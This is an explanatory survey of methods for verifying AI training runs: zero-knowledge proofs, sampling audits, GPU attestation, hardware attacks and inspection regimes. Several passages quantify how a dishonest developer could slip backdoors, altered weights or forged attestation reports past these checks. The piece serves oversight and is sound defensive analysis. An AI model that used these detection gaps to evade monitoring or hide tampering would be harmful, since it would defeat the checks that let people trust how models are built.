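Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, set out what such a proof should achieve. The developer publishes commitments to its dataset and model, which are short values that fix each one without revealing it. The developer then proves that running the declared training procedure on the committed data produced the committed model. The verifier learns nothing else about the data or the weights.

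Checking the proof has to take far less work than repeating the training, and random checks on the arithmetic make this possible. A simple checksum can catch a faulty chip but is too weak to stop a developer who cheats. For example, multiplying the row (1, 2) by a table with rows (3, 4) and (5, 6) gives (13, 16), but a developer could change the answer to (14, 15) and keep the same total. The verifier therefore picks random multipliers, such as 2 and 7, only after the developer has committed to an answer.

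| Answer | Simple total | Total with multipliers 2 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: 13, 16 | 29 | 138 |
| Altered: 14, 15 | 29 | 133 |

The expected total comes from the inputs. Applying the multipliers to the table's rows gives 3 × 2 + 4 × 7 = 34 and 5 × 2 + 6 × 7 = 52, so the expected total is 1 × 34 + 2 × 52 = 138. Real systems pick multipliers from an enormous range, so a false answer has almost no chance of passing. Cryptography lets the verifier run such checks on committed numbers without seeing them.

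A proof of a whole run would cover every step, which replaying a sample cannot do. If a faulty chip or a forged message had changed a gradient, the result would not follow from the declared procedure, and the developer could not produce a valid proof. The verifier would not need to trust the developer's machines or their manufacturers. Neither a proof nor a replay would expose poisoned text in the committed dataset.

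### The cost of proving a training step

Kaizen, a system built by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, needed 22 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the time at about 15 minutes, but even then a run of 10,000 steps would take 104 days to prove. However long the run, though, the proof is 1.36 megabytes and a verifier can check it in about a tenth of a second.

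*zkDL* (2023) reports a much shorter time for a different network of the same size. The two results are hard to compare because Kaizen also combines each new step with all the earlier ones into a single short proof. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes proofs for LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. According to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026), it worked on models with up to 13 billion weights.

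| System | Model | What it proves | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Image model, 10 million weights | One step on 16 images, combined with all earlier steps | 22 minutes |
| *zkDL* | Eight-layer network, 10 million weights | One step on 64 examples | Less than a second |
| *VeriLoRA* | Language model, 13 billion weights, most of them fixed | One fine-tuning step | About 250 seconds |
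| Liang and colleagues | Language model, 13 billion weights | The model's score on chosen text | 131 seconds for the operations tested |

Replay takes less time and data than cryptographic proof, even for very simple models. Srivastava and colleagues compared their replay method with an early zero-knowledge system on logistic regression, a basic statistical model. Training and proving took 72 seconds and produced a 350-megabyte proof, while training and auditing by replay took 7 seconds and required 106 kilobytes. For large models, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an estimate that existing proof methods would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, proving one hour of training would take the same machines about 57 years.

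Liang and colleagues avoid most of this overhead by proving a model's test results instead of its training. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the test text only after this commitment, so the developer cannot tune the model to it. The developer then proves the score without revealing the weights.

This would stop a company from advertising one model's scores and releasing another. It provides no evidence about how the company trained the model, and a backdoor would go undetected unless the auditor's text happened to contain the trigger. The proof also uses a copy of the model with weights converted to whole numbers, so its score could differ slightly from the score of the model customers use. The published times cover the model's main operations, measured separately.

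### A proposal for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a proof could cover a frontier run if the developer trained normally and proved only randomly chosen parts of the calculation. Their design has five stages:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer proves one complete training step on them.
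2. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. The developer publishes these hashes in a chain.
3. A separate device hashes the messages that pass between servers.
4. The auditor signs the end of the chain, which fixes the record, and then reveals which steps and numbers to check.
5. The developer reruns each chosen step from stored weights. It proves that the chosen numbers match the published hashes and follow from the declared procedure.

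The network device matters because the developer supplies every other record and could otherwise invent a consistent history of a run that never took place. The check is stronger if the auditor owns the device than if the device is the cluster's own network card, which attests to its firmware.

A successful proof shows that the chosen numbers in the chosen steps are correct. The developer can also commit to a limit, such as a maximum amount of computing, and prove at each checked step that the running total stays below it.

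Earlier systems convert a model's numbers to a form with exact arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the GPU's own calculation, including its rounding. The random-multiplier check doesn't work for this, because adding the numbers in a different order changes the rounding, which can make a correct answer fail. Their design instead recalculates individual numbers in the GPU's original order.

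For each large table of results, the auditor would check 4,605 numbers. If someone had altered 1 per cent of the table, the chance of missing every altered number would be 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. But a table in a model the size of Llama 3 405B can hold 33.5 million numbers. If a dishonest developer had altered just one, the auditor would have about a 1 in 7,300 chance of checking it.

An honest developer is in a stronger position to detect tampering. The design requires training to be exactly repeatable, so if an intruder changed even one number, a clean rerun of that step would produce a different hash. The developer would notice the change without sampling inside the step, but only if it reran that step and the intruder could not also tamper with the rerun.

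The authors' immediate aim is to enforce limits on computing, and sampling suits that purpose. Suppose a developer secretly trains on α times as much data as it declared. If the auditor checks the inputs of *Q* random steps, the chance of catching this is:

1 − α^(−*Q*)

Seven checks give a 99 per cent chance of catching a developer that doubled its data. Someone who plants a backdoor may need to add far less data. If the hidden text adds only 0.01 per cent to the dataset, the same formula gives about 46,000 checks for the same chance of catching it.

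### What has been measured and what has been calculated

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate, based only partly on experiments, that their design would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model like Llama 3 405B.

| Part of the design | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly repeatable training | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100s | 1.6 to 8.2% slower |
| Exactly repeatable all-reduce for tensor parallelism | Measured on the exchange alone | 64 to 89% less bandwidth |
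| Hashing during training | Estimated | 0.5 to 1.5% slower |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | Calculated | 81 terabytes |
| Proving one complete step | Calculated | Seven hours on 1,024 GPUs |
| Open-design network device at 400 gigabits per second | Not yet built | No result |

The estimate of 2 to 10 per cent leaves out the bandwidth lost in tensor parallelism, which large runs normally use. According to the paper, this loss could add another 6 to 10 per cent to each step. A faster all-reduce designed to avoid it has not been built. The proving times also assume a speed that, according to the paper, may be optimistic.

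The suggested checks would be affordable, at about $326,000 for a $100 million training run. The auditor would check ten of the run's 100,000 steps in full and small parts of others, so a single altered step would have only a one in 10,000 chance of being checked in full.

Accidental errors could also make an honest developer look dishonest. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 cases of silent data corruption in a run of 10 million GPU-hours. The same run would have about five cases at the rate ByteDance measured.

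The paper lists 13 open problems. The most serious is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a large language model in the GPU's own number format. The first target is a model of one million weights, and according to the paper, failure there would mean redesigning the method. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training runs spread over several data centres, traffic between GPUs inside a server, and mixture-of-experts models. Many current frontier models would fall outside it for at least one of these reasons.

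The authors expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months of June 2026. The work is at an early stage, so "possible" in the title means that they have found no fundamental obstacle. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, a funding request for similar research, describes building prototypes as future work.

### From a chip's secret key to a signed report

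Attestation is already on the market. Confidential computing runs the customer's software in a trusted execution environment on the main processor and encrypts its memory. NVIDIA has extended this protection to GPUs since the H100. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructed how an H100 shows that it is genuine:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip. Only a security processor inside the GPU can use it.
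2. When the GPU starts, code built permanently into the chip checks the signature on the first piece of firmware. Each piece then checks the next before running it.
3. The GPU combines its secret with hashes of the firmware to create another key, which it uses to sign reports.
4. The GPU signs a report containing 64 records, each with a hash of part of its firmware or settings.
5. Software in the protected memory checks the signature through a chain of certificates that ends with NVIDIA. It then compares the hashes with a list of approved values.

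The main processor issues a similar report on the software loaded when the protected system started. The two reports can show that a server started with approved firmware and an approved training program. If an intruder had replaced the GPU's firmware, the GPU's report would fail the comparison. A developer could publish the reports with a record of the data. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a proof of concept for this.

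Attestation reports, like provenance records, identify software but do not check its results. A defective chip could sign a valid report and still calculate a wrong gradient, and approved software can contain bugs.

Attestation moves much of the trust from the developer to the chip maker. NVIDIA makes the GPU, issues its certificates, publishes the approved values and runs the service that lists cancelled certificates. Most of the software involved is closed-source. Researchers examined six routes by which data travels between the main processor and the GPU, but could not judge the security of the route used by CUDA, the software through which most AI programs control the GPU.

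### Thousands of GPUs and the network between them

A signed report from one GPU covers only a small part of a large run. For H100 and H200 servers, NVIDIA offers a mode that protects eight GPUs and the four switches between them, and its attestation covers both. The links between those GPUs stay unencrypted. On Blackwell, NVIDIA also supports up to eight GPUs, and the links are encrypted.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured how much confidential computing slows training on eight B200s. Each training step took 13 per cent longer for a model with 41 billion weights and 11 per cent longer for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size. Almost all the extra time was spent encrypting data sent between GPUs. When the first model used 8-bit numbers for much of its arithmetic, the slowdown rose to 24 per cent, because the calculations became faster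 while the amount of data to encrypt stayed the same.

The obstacle is greater between servers because confidential computing blocks GPUDirect RDMA. The data has to pass through the main processor instead, over an encrypted connection that carries about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU, a fifth of what a 400-gigabit network card can carry. The benchmark did not measure training across several servers, so the effect on a large run is unknown. A newer standard would let a GPU and a network card exchange data inside the protected area, but the tested system did not support it.

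Researchers at a May 2026 workshop on verifying AI development similarly concluded that current confidential computing is typically unsuitable for large-scale training and for running the biggest models, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

NVIDIA's next generation extends the protection from a single server to an entire rack. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* describes attestation and encrypted links across the rack, and network encryption at up to 800 gigabits per second. It lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, but does not say whether any of them uses it to train models.

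A run on 16,000 GPUs would still span many racks. An outsider would need a valid attestation report for every machine and evidence that gradients came only from those machines. Otherwise, one unattested server could send false gradients to thousands of attested ones.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

The protection is meant to work even if an attacker controls the server's operating system, its BMC and the connections between its chips. It doesn't cover every kind of attack, and researchers have found flaws in what it is meant to cover.

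| Target | Access needed | Possible effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and data connections without encryption | Ability to intercept the signals | Reconstructing a model | Confidential computing encrypts both |
| The main processor's protected memory | Varies; usually control of the server | Loss of protection for the GPU as well | Firmware and microcode updates from AMD and Intel |
| Command channel to the H100 | Control of the server's operating system | Repeating, reordering or dropping commands | Researchers reported it to NVIDIA and advised encrypting the whole channel |
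| Inside of the GPU package | Possession of the chip and specialist equipment | Reading data from the connections inside | Outside the protection NVIDIA offers |

The command channel matters most for integrity. An attacker could not read or change the contents of commands, but might still disturb the order in which the GPU's control processor executed them. The IBM and Ohio State researchers describe this as a partial weakness and do not report using it to alter a model.

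Attacks that involve opening the chip are difficult and could easily destroy it, which is the usual argument for excluding them. That argument is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about a dishonest technician, but weaker when the data centre's owner is the suspect, because a state could buy many chips and accept ruining most of them. If it extracted one chip's secret key, it could sign false reports that looked genuine.

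For this reason, participants at the AViD workshop called for enclosures that prevent physical tampering or at least record it. They also discussed sensors that measure a data centre's power use from outside. These measurements are coarse, but they do not depend on a key inside a chip that the suspected party owns.

### Special hardware or better proofs

Some researchers want to add hardware designed for verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a secure processor attached to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, including the weights, and control which other chips the chip may communicate with. An enclosure around both would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing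 chips.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a few companies control the design of such hardware, so a country would have to trust a foreign firm and its suppliers. They also expect custom chips to take six to ten years. They say an open design would reduce this dependence but take even longer, because countries would have to agree on it.

Scher and Thiergart's two-year estimate covers designing and testing an addition to existing chips. The estimate of six to ten years covers new chips, from specification through manufacture and certification to installation across whole clusters. Even if the two-year project succeeded, installing the addition on thousands of machines would take more time.

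The objection about suppliers also partly applies to the zero-knowledge design, which needs a trustworthy device on the network. The version that could use existing equipment relies on a supplier's attested network card. The stronger version needs an open device that nobody has built, though that device would still be a much smaller piece of hardware to inspect than a processor attached to every GPU.

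### Checking training in another country

A government that signs an agreement on AI may want to check what the other side is training. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre keep a register of what its chips did and let inspectors rerun a random part of the declared work. Inspectors would start each rerun from one snapshot of the weights and compare the result with the next.

Inspectors would need to handle the other side's code and weights, so the rerun would take place in a data centre that both sides trusted to keep them secret. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". By contrast, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, predicts that with serious effort countries could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years, using special hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked.

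*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also favours checking work by rerunning it. Devices on the network would record traffic, and isolated machines would repeat a random sample of the work. The paper keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they mature enough to become the better choice.

These plans mostly aim to find secret training runs. Suppose inspectors account for 95 per cent of the time on 10,000 chips over a 30-day month. That leaves 360,000 chip-hours unaccounted for, and at that rate a secret run needing 10 million chip-hours would take 28 months. Altering a checkpoint takes almost no computing time, so the same inspection could easily miss it. To find tampering, inspectors would have to check that each snapshot followed from the one before, as the Witnesses system does for small models.

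### What a customer or government can verify now

Law in this area has focused on how much computing is used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than about 10²⁵ calculations. A US executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ until it was revoked in 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that both relied on developers' own reports. Even an accurate total would be no evidence that the gradients and weights had not been tampered with.

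Developers have shown more interest in verifying finished models. Anthropic has committed to a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's answers so that others could link them to a particular set of weights. This would help reveal a model swapped after testing, but it would not reveal weights altered during training, and neither would a signature on a model file.

| Question | What an outsider can check | What they still have to trust |
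|---|---|---|
| Is this the file that the publisher signed? | The file's hash and signature | The publisher's account of the training |
| Did this server start with approved software? | An attestation report, if the provider supplies one | The chip makers and the security of the building |
| Which weights produced this answer? | Little, unless the provider offers attestation | The provider |
| Did a frontier model's training follow the declared procedure? | Nothing directly, without access to the developer's records | The developer's records and staff |

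Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test some frontier models, but the AViD summary notes that they often have limited resources and little insight into how developers build the models. AViD participants suggested future research on evidence about training.

A government can make up for some missing technology by demanding access. It could send inspectors to a data centre, require a developer to keep signed checkpoints, and have its own experts replay selected steps on the premises. Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers, neither of which needs new hardware. These may be the best ways to detect tampering ordered by executives, who could have the technical records changed but would still need engineers to do the work.
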